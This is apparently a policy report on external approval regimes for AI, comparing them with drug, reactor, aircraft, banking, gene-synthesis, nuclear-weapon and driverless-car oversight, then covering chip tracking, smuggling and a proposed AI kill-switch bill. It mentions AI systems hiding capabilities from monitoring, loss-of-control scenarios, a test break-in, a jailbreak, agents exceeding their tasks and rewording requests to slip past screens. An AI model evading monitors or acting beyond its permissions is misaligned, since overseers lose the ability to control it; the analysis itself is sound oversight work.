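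Reviewers may also pay less attention over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 28% in their first tenth of reviews to 42% in their last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the change, but the drop in comments suggests reviewers were also looking less closely.

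In the experiment described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people approved 40% to 67% of the prompts in which an agent was exceeding its task, depending on how the system chose what to ask them. Some users stop reviewing altogether. In 80 of the 290 reports of problems with agents and files covered by *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the user had let the agent act without asking.

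Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and re-examining long runs of approvals. A gatekeeper could also mix in harmful test requests that cannot be executed and measure how many its staff approve, which would help show whether they were still reading the requests. At the narrow gate, only about nine real harmful actions a day would reach the reviewers, so ten test requests a day would roughly double their practice at refusing.

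## What approval regimes in other fields show

Governments have run outside approval regimes for decades in fields where a mistake can kill people or fund a crime. Some are slow reviews, in which experts spend months or years on a drug or reactor before anyone may sell or run it. Others are fast checks, in which a bank or DNA manufacturer decides whether a single payment or order may go ahead. Reviewing an AI model before release resembles a slow review, while approving an agent's payment resembles a fast check.

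### Medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained its power to hold back drugs after a medicine killed more than 100 people. In 1937 a company sold a liquid treatment for strep throat that contained a poison used in antifreeze. The company had tested the liquid for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the remaining medicine.

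A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but it gave the FDA only 60 days to object. If the FDA stayed silent, the company could start selling. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept thalidomide off the American market from 1960 mainly by repeatedly telling the manufacturer that its application was incomplete, which restarted the clock. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA 180 days, required proof that a drug works, and made companies wait for approval. OpenAI's proposed federal review has the same weakness as the 1938 law, because it lets a developer release a model once the deadline has passed.

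Thalidomide reached some Americans without FDA approval because the manufacturer had given it to more than 1,000 doctors as an experimental drug. *Certified Safe* reports 17 abnormal births in the United States. An AI approval requirement that covered only general release would leave a similar gap, because developers could still give previews to selected partners without approval.

Today a company studies a compound's toxicity and then tests it on people in several phases, with thousands of patients in the largest trials. A team of FDA experts then has six to ten months to decide whether to approve the drug. The median review fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even though the FDA approved more drugs in 2022. *Certified Safe* attributes the faster reviews to accumulated experience, but the fees companies have paid since 1992 probably mattered at least as much, because they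 let the FDA hire more reviewers. The fee for a full application was about $4.3 million in fiscal year 2025.

The FDA often refuses applications for new drugs. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin, Yasinskaya and colleagues, 2014) examined 302 such applications from 2000 to 2012. The FDA approved half on first submission and 73.5% eventually. Companies also drop most candidates before applying, and only about 8% of drugs that enter human trials reach the market.

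Even trials with a few thousand patients can easily miss a risk that does great damage once millions of people take the drug. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

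Delaying a drug's approval can also cause deaths. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that the Trump administration was considering releasing advanced AI models only after they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an opinion piece written in reply, attributes tens of thousands of deaths per decade to FDA delays. It says officials tolerate these deaths because the public blames the FDA for a drug that harms people but not for a drug that arrives late.

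The same piece contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that many AI models last, though most of those years go on research and trials rather than the FDA's review. Even so, an 11-month review would use up 73% to 110% of such a model's life. The FDA can move much faster in an emergency. It authorised Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine three weeks after the company applied, but by then a trial with about 44,000 people had produced its main result. An AI reviewer with 30 days has to create much of the evidence in that time.

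The FDA also weighs how much good a drug does. A highly toxic cancer drug may deserve approval because the cancer is worse. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* argues that regulators should judge safety and efficacy together, and that AI policy has focused on risk and neglected whether systems work. Without a measure of a model's benefits, a reviewer could reject it even when those benefits outweigh its risks.

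### Nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judges new reactors largely by checking applicants' analyses of possible accidents, because nobody can test a design by causing a meltdown. A common benchmark is that core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) reviews are slow and expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, applied at the end of 2016, and the NRC certified its design in January 2023. The company said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its application. The review of a more powerful version took only about 22 months, ending in May 2025, partly because NuScale could build on the earlier analysis. That same month, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

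Even when a plant's design is certified, the owner needs a licence for that particular plant. Under the traditional procedure, the owner gets one permit to construct it and another to run it. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) suggested a similar sequence for AI. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need a second to train a frontier model in them and then a third to release it. The early permits matter because someone could steal a finished model before any release review began.

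Formal refusals are rare because most weak applicants revise their plans or withdraw, so a low refusal rate is poor evidence that a gatekeeper is lenient. One refusal came in January 2022, when the NRC turned down an application from Oklo, another designer of small reactors, because the company had not supplied enough information about accidents and safety systems.

The NRC's decision about Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, is better evidence of leniency. In autumn 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year so its owner could look for cracks. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Nobody was hurt. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay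 largely to limit the owner's losses. The NRC owned no share of the plant and had all the legal power it needed, yet it hesitated to impose a large cost on a company without proof of danger.

### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) usually takes years to approve a new type of aircraft. The agency and the manufacturer agree on the requirements and on the tests and analyses that will show the aircraft meets them. A failure that could destroy a large passenger aircraft must be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

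Nobody can demonstrate such a rate through test flights alone. A test programme of 5,000 hours without a catastrophic failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate was below about one in 1,700 hours. Engineers make up the difference by calculating how often each part will fail and adding backups. *Certified Safe* takes the FAA's process as its main model for AI. A regulator would authorise training, agree on a list of requirements with the developer during training, and check the results before release. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that the list would be hard to write. A larger difficulty is that nobody knows how to calculate the chance of dangerous behaviour from a model's weights, as an engineer can calculate the chance of failure for a hydraulic pump, so the reviewer would have only test results to rely on.

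The FAA has too few staff to check everything itself, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to act on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Boeing had applied in 2012 to amend the 737's 1967 certificate, and the FAA granted the amendment in March 2017.

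The 737 MAX included software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, let it rely on a single sensor, and assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements.

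A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. The FAA then estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on one. A second crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346, and the FAA grounded the fleet for 20 months. *Certified Safe* praises the FAA because American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, an impressive record that excludes both MAX crashes because they happened abroad.

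The FAA withholds approval until the manufacturer satisfies the agency and, like the NRC, seldom refuses outright. Boeing's 737 MAX 7, for example, first flew in 2018 and still had no certificate at the end of 2025.

An AI regulator with too few experts would feel the same pressure to delegate. The evaluators Anthropic proposes would at least work outside the developer, whereas Boeing paid the FAA's delegates. The 737 MAX also shows the danger of reviewing only what a company presents as a change to an approved product. Developers would submit most AI model updates this way.

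### Bank screening

Banks run two checks that people often confuse. Before a payment leaves, software compares the names on it with government sanctions lists, and a US bank must stop a payment that matches. This gate normally takes seconds, unless a person has to review a possible match. Banks also look for patterns that suggest money laundering, but they usually report these to the government after the money has moved, and US banks generally have 30 days to do so.

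The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, surveyed 19 banks about their anti-money-laundering checks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). The banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year, filed about 640,000 reports and spent about $2.4 billion, or $150 per alert. About 4% of the alerts led to a report. At the typical bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports, so roughly one alert in 600 led to an inquiry. The reports are probably more useful than these figures suggest, because the banks wanted lighter rules and investigators also search old reports without telling the bank.

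Criminals launder far more money than governments recover. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities seized perhaps 0.2% of such money. The estimate is rough and old, and it doesn't include crimes that screening deterred. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that checks at every bank stop most laundering.

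TD Bank shows how a gatekeeper can fail to check most of what passes through it. When the bank pleaded guilty in October 2024, the US Justice Department said the bank had left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, outside automatic monitoring between January 2018 and April 2024. Managers had been trying to hold down costs. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts, and one of them bribed employees with gift cards. The bank paid about $3 billion in penalties. A company that agreed to screen AI agents' actions would also have a financial incentive to check fewer of them.

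### Gene synthesis orders

Companies that make DNA to order can refuse a customer who wants part of a dangerous virus. Software compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and the company checks who the customer is. The comparison is quick, but if it finds a match, a specialist may need days to find out why the customer wants the DNA. Companies publish little about how often they refuse.

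The International Gene Synthesis Consortium estimates that its members, who promise to screen orders, hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. A customer can take a rejected order to a company in the other 20%. Screening also puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because a gene of 1,000 bases sells for $90 at nine cents a base, and an hour of a specialist's time could wipe out the profit. In 2024 the US government made screening a condition of buying DNA with federal research money, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a revision of that policy.

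With the FBI's knowledge, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the companies by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 of them. Thirty-six shipped the fragments, according to results made public in 2024. Doing so was legal, so the test exposed a gap in the rules as well as weak screening.

AI has made the comparison harder. Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign 72 dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked different but their function might survive. Screening software missed many of the more than 70,000 variants. After its developers updated it, it caught about 97% of those most likely to work. The team used computer predictions to estimate which variants would work and did not make the proteins, so nobody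 knows how many of the missed ones were dangerous.

A 3% miss rate would be excellent against someone who tried only once. But if each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, someone who could try 50 variants unnoticed would get at least one through about 78% of the time. The gate therefore depends on companies noticing repeated attempts and telling each other about them. The same would be true if an AI agent kept rewording a request.

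### Codes and two-person rules for nuclear weapons

Many US nuclear weapons carry a permissive action link, a lock that keeps the weapon from working until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for weapons in Europe in June 1962, when allied forces had American warheads on their own bases. The crew holding the weapon doesn't have the code. Under the two-person rule, nobody may work on a weapon alone, and each person must be able to notice if the other does something wrong. To launch a Minuteman missile, two officers turn their keys together, and normally a second crew at another site must do the same.

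These checks take minutes and use very little evidence. The crews verify that an order is genuine but don't judge whether it is wise. The president can order a launch without anyone else's consent, so the codes restrain soldiers and thieves but not the president. No public record shows how often a crew has refused an order because it failed the check.

The main drawback of code locks on nuclear weapons is that a weapon might not work when its owner wants to use it. British missile submarines have no such locks, because an enemy's first strike might kill everyone able to send the code. Britain accepts the risk of an unauthorised launch so that its submarines could still fire in that case. Most AI operations don't pose this problem, since little is lost if an agent has to wait. It could arise with agents that defend a power grid against an attack that also cuts off contact with whoever approves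 their actions.

People can also stop carrying out the checks. On 29 August 2007, airmen in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber without noticing that they had nuclear warheads, and a crew flew them to Louisiana the next day. Several teams had skipped or rushed inspections that would have revealed the warheads, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realised. Nuclear weapons are among the US military's most closely guarded objects, so a company whose staff approve hundreds of agent actions a day should expect them to skip or rush checks more often.

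### Driverless cars in California

California already requires outside approval for an AI system that acts in public. A company needs permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to put driverless cars on the road, and also approval from the California Public Utilities Commission to run them as a taxi service.

Under the California DMV's April 2026 rules, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial use. Each of the two testing stages requires 50,000 miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe and that the company operates it safely. The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules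 Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the DMV will judge the substance of the safety case and may bring in outside experts. Before commercial use, the company's testing must satisfy the DMV that the vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define.

Regulators can spot clumsy driving over the required mileage but learn almost nothing about the risk of deaths. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it killed people no more often than American drivers do. That is 2,750 times the 100,000 miles California requires. Most of the evidence about rare accidents therefore comes after approval, and the early stages mainly limit how many people the cars can hurt before then. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) lists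 30 companies that could test with a safety driver in March 2025, but only a few had permission for commercial use.

Approval by the California Public Utilities Commission adds time. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, applied on 26 March 2025 to serve a larger area and got an answer 54 days later, according to the Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0003* (2025). Its next application to expand took 198 days, from 28 January to 14 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The later application involved a new vehicle, and Waymo had to supplement it, which may explain some of the difference.

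The DMV's best-known refusal involved a company it had already approved, the General Motors subsidiary Cruise. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked and stopped with the woman underneath it, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met the DMV the next day and played a video that ended at the first stop. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) states that Cruise did not mention the dragging and that officials learned of it from another agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise could demand a hearing, but the suspension stayed in force in the meantime. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

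Cruise had also left the dragging out of a written report to the federal road safety agency. It later admitted this and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. The DMV had the power to stop the cars but depended on Cruise for the evidence, and 22 days passed between the accident and the suspension. A reviewer of AI models who sees only what the developer chooses to show has the same problem.

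The April 2026 rules gave the DMV narrower tools, including limits on where, how fast and in what weather a company's cars may drive. On 5 November that year, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV used one of these tools to bar Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The cars kept running on city streets. Waymo says the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

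The DMV acted within a week of those incidents, but nearly six months after similar ones on 18 May. Earlier corrective measures had not solved the problem. To return to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Meanwhile, it plans to continue freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car. If Waymo's cars crash less often on freeways than human drivers do, the ban could cause some injuries by sending passengers back to ordinary cars.

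The DMV's response was far more precise than the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But the DMV had an easier job, because it is easy to tell whether a car is on a freeway. A regulator that barred a chatbot from helping hackers would have to define that help and recognise it in millions of conversations, many of them with people who work to protect software.

Two other parts of the rules could be useful for AI. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes of getting the message. Companies also need the DMV to modify their permit before they make any of seven listed changes, including changes to the level of automation and the days of operation. An AI law could likewise list the model changes that require a new review, which would be clearer than asking whether an update is "material".

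### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Advocates of AI regulation have mostly borrowed from the FDA. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew general principles for overseeing the most capable models from the FDA's methods. The AI Now Institute (2024) was more guarded. It took lessons from the FDA about prior approval in a changing market but did not treat the agency as a road map for AI.

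Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a leading history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on required experiments. They credit it with making companies test more than they otherwise would, because a regulator usually demands more proof than a company would demand of itself.

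Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless conclude that simply copying the FDA would work poorly for frontier AI. The product is hard to define, and several companies may share the work of building and running it. Some possible harms are so unfamiliar that nobody can estimate their probability. Harm can also spread well beyond the user, whereas a drug mostly endangers the patient who hopes to benefit from it. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, and they expect regulators to learn from other forms of AI regulation and from better tests, which could remove some of the obstacles.

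Software is also easy to copy. The FDA can correct a mistaken approval because a factory has to make every pill, and inspectors can seize what it has made. Nobody can seize every copy of a model's open weights, so the decision to release them would have to be right the first time.

Developers can change a hosted model every week, while a drug's formula stays the same for decades. If every weekly update needed a 30-day review, about four would be waiting at any time, and users would always have a version about a month old. If updates needed no review, the model in use would soon be very different from the approved one. California's list of changes is a reasonable compromise for cars, but a little extra training can alter a model in ways that its developer did not intend and would not know to report.

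General-purpose models have no single intended use for a regulator to approve. The FDA approves a drug for named conditions, but American doctors may prescribe it for others, and studies have found that about a fifth of prescriptions are for unapproved uses. A trained doctor still decides whether such a use makes sense for the patient, whereas no one makes that judgment when someone asks a chatbot for help with a chemistry problem. Fast checks largely avoid this difficulty because they are applied to the use itself, so bank and DNA screening are better precedents for AI than their poor catch rates suggest.

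Finally, slow reviews depend on endpoints, which are results that everyone agrees in advance will count as success or failure. A cancer trial may measure how many patients are alive after two years. Reactor and aircraft designers have numerical targets for accidents. Smith wrote in January 2024 that the science of AI evaluation was in its infancy, and in October 2026 METR still could not confidently rule out misalignment in Anthropic's models. A legislature could pick a pass mark anyway, as China did with its 1,000 questions, but developers would then train their models to reach it whether or not it measured the danger.

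The table matches each regime with the AI gate it most resembles.

| Regime | Closest AI gate | What AI regulators could copy | Where the likeness breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Release review | Silence does not count as approval | No agreed endpoints and no single intended use |
| Nuclear reactors | Licences for data centres and training runs | Permission before construction and again before use | A thief can copy a model but not a reactor |
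| Aircraft | Release review with delegated testing | A list of requirements agreed in advance | Nobody can calculate a model's failure rate from its parts |
| Bank screening | Checks on agents' payments and cloud customers | A check on each transaction, whatever product the customer uses | Agents can split and repeat requests far faster than people |
| Gene synthesis | Checks on agents' orders for dangerous materials | Shared screening tools that companies update after tests | Many digital actions need no outside supplier |
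| Nuclear weapons | Permission for rare, irreversible agent actions | Codes kept away from whoever carries out the action | A few trained crews, against millions of agents |
| Driverless cars | Staged release and limits on particular uses | Restrictions on one kind of use instead of a full shutdown | A freeway has clear edges, but a dangerous topic does not |

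## Monitoring compliance and enforcing a refusal

A gatekeeper can refuse only the operators who ask for permission. It has to find the others, and it needs the legal power and practical means to shut them down.

### Finding computing that nobody approved

The most useful record would be a register of every advanced chip and its owner, updated at each sale. Without one, each seller knows only its own customers. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed, the Singapore data centre company suspected of supplying China, on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025. But other Nvidia customers kept sending chips to Megaspeed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026).

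Counting chips after delivery is hard even for their maker. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. At the US government's request, Nvidia audited the company late that year and could find only about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If the 50,000 chips the audit did not find were all H100s, they could perform a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 58 days.

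It is easier to find out who owns chips than where they are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company, but that the data centres it had identified held only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so a government with access to tax and customs records should do better.

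A cloud company's records help only if it reports to the gatekeeper, and a developer can rent from a company abroad that doesn't. Satellites and electricity records don't depend on anyone's cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centers down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites are hard to distinguish from ordinary buildings. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

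A site at the 10-megawatt limit would need about 290 days for a 10²⁶ FLOP run. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same model to a third within a year, the site could train that model in about 97 days. Satellite monitoring therefore works well for finding the largest projects, but it will miss a growing number of dangerous ones as training requires less compute.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five ways to locate exported chips: physical inspections, video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software and geolocation. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with one of the researchers, reports that only physical inspections and the timed-signal checks described earlier were accurate, secure, verifiable and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more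 diverted chips per dollar than signal checks did. The researchers still recommend inspections for following up leads, which makes sense because a failed signal check doesn't show where the chip went.

Staff are the best source on what the chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say the programmes' effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. Secret projects choose people who are unlikely to talk, so the real chances are probably lower.

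### How many chips are smuggled

Export licences for chips are the oldest AI gate, and smugglers have got many chips past it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

Epoch reached this figure in two ways. It started with indictments and news reports, which together allege that smugglers diverted the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling gave a median of about 530,000. Epoch also multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each sold, which gave about 700,000.

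The greatest uncertainty is what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch assumed a middle value of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%. The same known cases would imply eight times as much smuggling at 10% as at 80%. Epoch based the 25% partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

Trade records provide a separate check on estimates of chip smuggling. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap supports the estimates but doesn't prove them. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records as well as trade data and found that restricted chips were still reaching China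 through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

US authorities have secretly put location trackers in some chip shipments to catch smugglers, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). There is still no public total of diverted chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he probably became aware around 2025 that smuggling might be happening, but he gave no count.

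A cluster of 660,000 H100s could perform a 10²⁶ FLOP run in less than five days, but the smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers, who may pay 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The controls have therefore made large training runs in China more expensive and harder to organise, but have not prevented them. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, mostly legally until the November rule, and Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

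### The AI Kill Switch Act as an enforcement design

Once a gatekeeper has found a violation, it has to be able to stop the operation. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill (H.R. 9917), would give the Department of Homeland Security this power over large hosted AI services. Companies could start their services without asking for approval, so the bill would create an emergency stop rather than an external gate.

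The bill would apply to an AI system if its development used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, the company offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The computing threshold has the same weakness as the one in SB 1047, because a fall in computing prices can exempt an equally large training run. The department could correct for this, since it would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

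Each company would have to be able to do four things:

1. stop the system from producing answers;
2. cut off all users;
3. suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
4. shut the system down.

The third ability matters most for everyday enforcement. In June, Anthropic could not tell foreign users from Americans, so it cut off everyone. A company that could isolate a dangerous pattern of use might have to block only a few accounts.

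The department could issue an emergency order after any of four kinds of incident: interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down; unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage; a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring; or a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is far too long if agents are still spreading through other companies' computers.

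None of this applies to incidents during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or other structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) notes that the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill would therefore probably not cover the break-in that gave it urgency. It would probably not cover the jailbreak that led to the June suspension either, since nobody has shown that the jailbreak caused harm or that Fable pursued a goal of its own.

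The department would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and its order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The department would also have to consider requiring companies to prepare milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one ability, or moving customers to an earlier version. These measures could matter a great deal to a hospital or power company that relies on the system. The bill requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure.

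After an order, the company would preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn its users, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance through an audit, the activity records, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. In June, the government depended on Anthropic's cooperation. A duty to verify would make it harder for a less cooperative company to secretly keep a system running.

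Ordinary violations could bring fines of up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. At its maximum, the higher fine would total $7.3 billion over a year. That would ruin a company that earned $500 million a year from its system, but one that earned $20 billion could find it cheaper to pay the fine than to obey. For the largest developers, the main threat would be a lawsuit by the Attorney General, because executives who defy a court order can go to jail.

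A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. The department would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. This is much better than Anthropic's position in June, when there was no deadline for answering it. But the bill omits an important protection by setting no time limit on an order and no standard for lifting one.

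Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the new session in January. Otherwise, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Copies and operators beyond reach

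A shutdown order to a developer cannot affect weights that people have already downloaded. The department could order a large company to stop selling access to the same model, but smaller hosts would fall below the bill's revenue threshold, and private users could keep running their copies.

Operators can also split their work to stay below a threshold, and training across several sites makes each site smaller and less conspicuous. Slow connections between sites still make distributed training inefficient for the largest runs, but researchers are working to improve it for ordinary commercial reasons.

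Operators abroad may be able to ignore a national order. The Kill Switch Act would let the department investigate outside the United States where other laws allow, but it would struggle to collect a fine from a foreign company with no American assets. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that people will get around any single point of control. That is a good reason to combine several gates, including checks on agents' actions, which don't depend on where the model came from.

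### What a delay is worth

If a foreign or open model of equal ability arrives in six months, a national refusal delays access to that ability by at most about six months. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. That estimate is now almost a year old, and the lag for a particular skill can be much shorter, as Anthropic's comparison of Fable with Kimi K2.7 showed.

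The value of the time depends mainly on what defenders do with it. Suppose attackers with a new model would do $1 billion of damage a month until defenders had fixed the flaws it could exploit, which would take 12 months at full speed. Releasing the model immediately would lead to $12 billion of damage. Suppose also that each month of refusal costs the public $400 million in lost benefits. (All these figures are invented.)

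If an equally capable model arrives elsewhere after seven months and defenders have worked at full speed, only five months of repairs remain and the damage falls to $5 billion. Refusal then saves $7 billion and costs $2.8 billion, a net gain of $4.2 billion. If defenders have done nothing, the attacks start seven months later and the $2.8 billion is wasted. The table shows the net value for other cases.

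| Pace of repairs during the refusal | Equal model after 4 months | After 7 months | After 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | $2.4 billion | $4.2 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Half speed | $0.4 billion | $0.7 billion | $1.4 billion |
| No repairs | −$1.6 billion | −$2.8 billion | −$5.6 billion |

In the full-speed case with a 14-month lag, the gatekeeper allows the release after 12 months, when the repairs are finished. Refusal does more good than harm in this example if defenders work at more than 40% of full speed, whatever the lag. A longer lag increases both the benefit of a useful refusal and the harm from a pointless one.

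Defenders could use the time to fix widely used software, replace weak passwords and update the programs that screen DNA orders. A refusal works best if trusted defenders can use the new model in the meantime. The June suspension at first prevented users of Mythos 5 from doing so.

A seven-month delay is too short for some repairs. On 2 December 2026 the NSA and large technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI had put current systems at risk. A big organisation may need years to do that, so in seven months it could upgrade only its most important systems.

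A refusal can also lengthen the lag, because rivals can't train their models on the outputs of a model they can't use. But it can't create a lag where none exists. Officials should therefore test the best foreign and open models for the dangerous skill before they refuse an American one.

### An inspectorate for AI

International rules could allow more time because they would also cover rivals. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear power peacefully. The AI agency would set safety standards, check that countries and companies followed them, and share the benefits of frontier AI. About 92% of UN members belong to the IAEA, which suggests countries will accept inspections if they get something in return.

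Belfield proposes a separate agreement that would reward countries with access to chips. Only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced ones. Members would first give each chip an identity and record it in a register, then track changes of ownership and audit a random sample. In theory, withholding chips should be easier than withholding nuclear equipment, because many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has six to 59 manufacturers.

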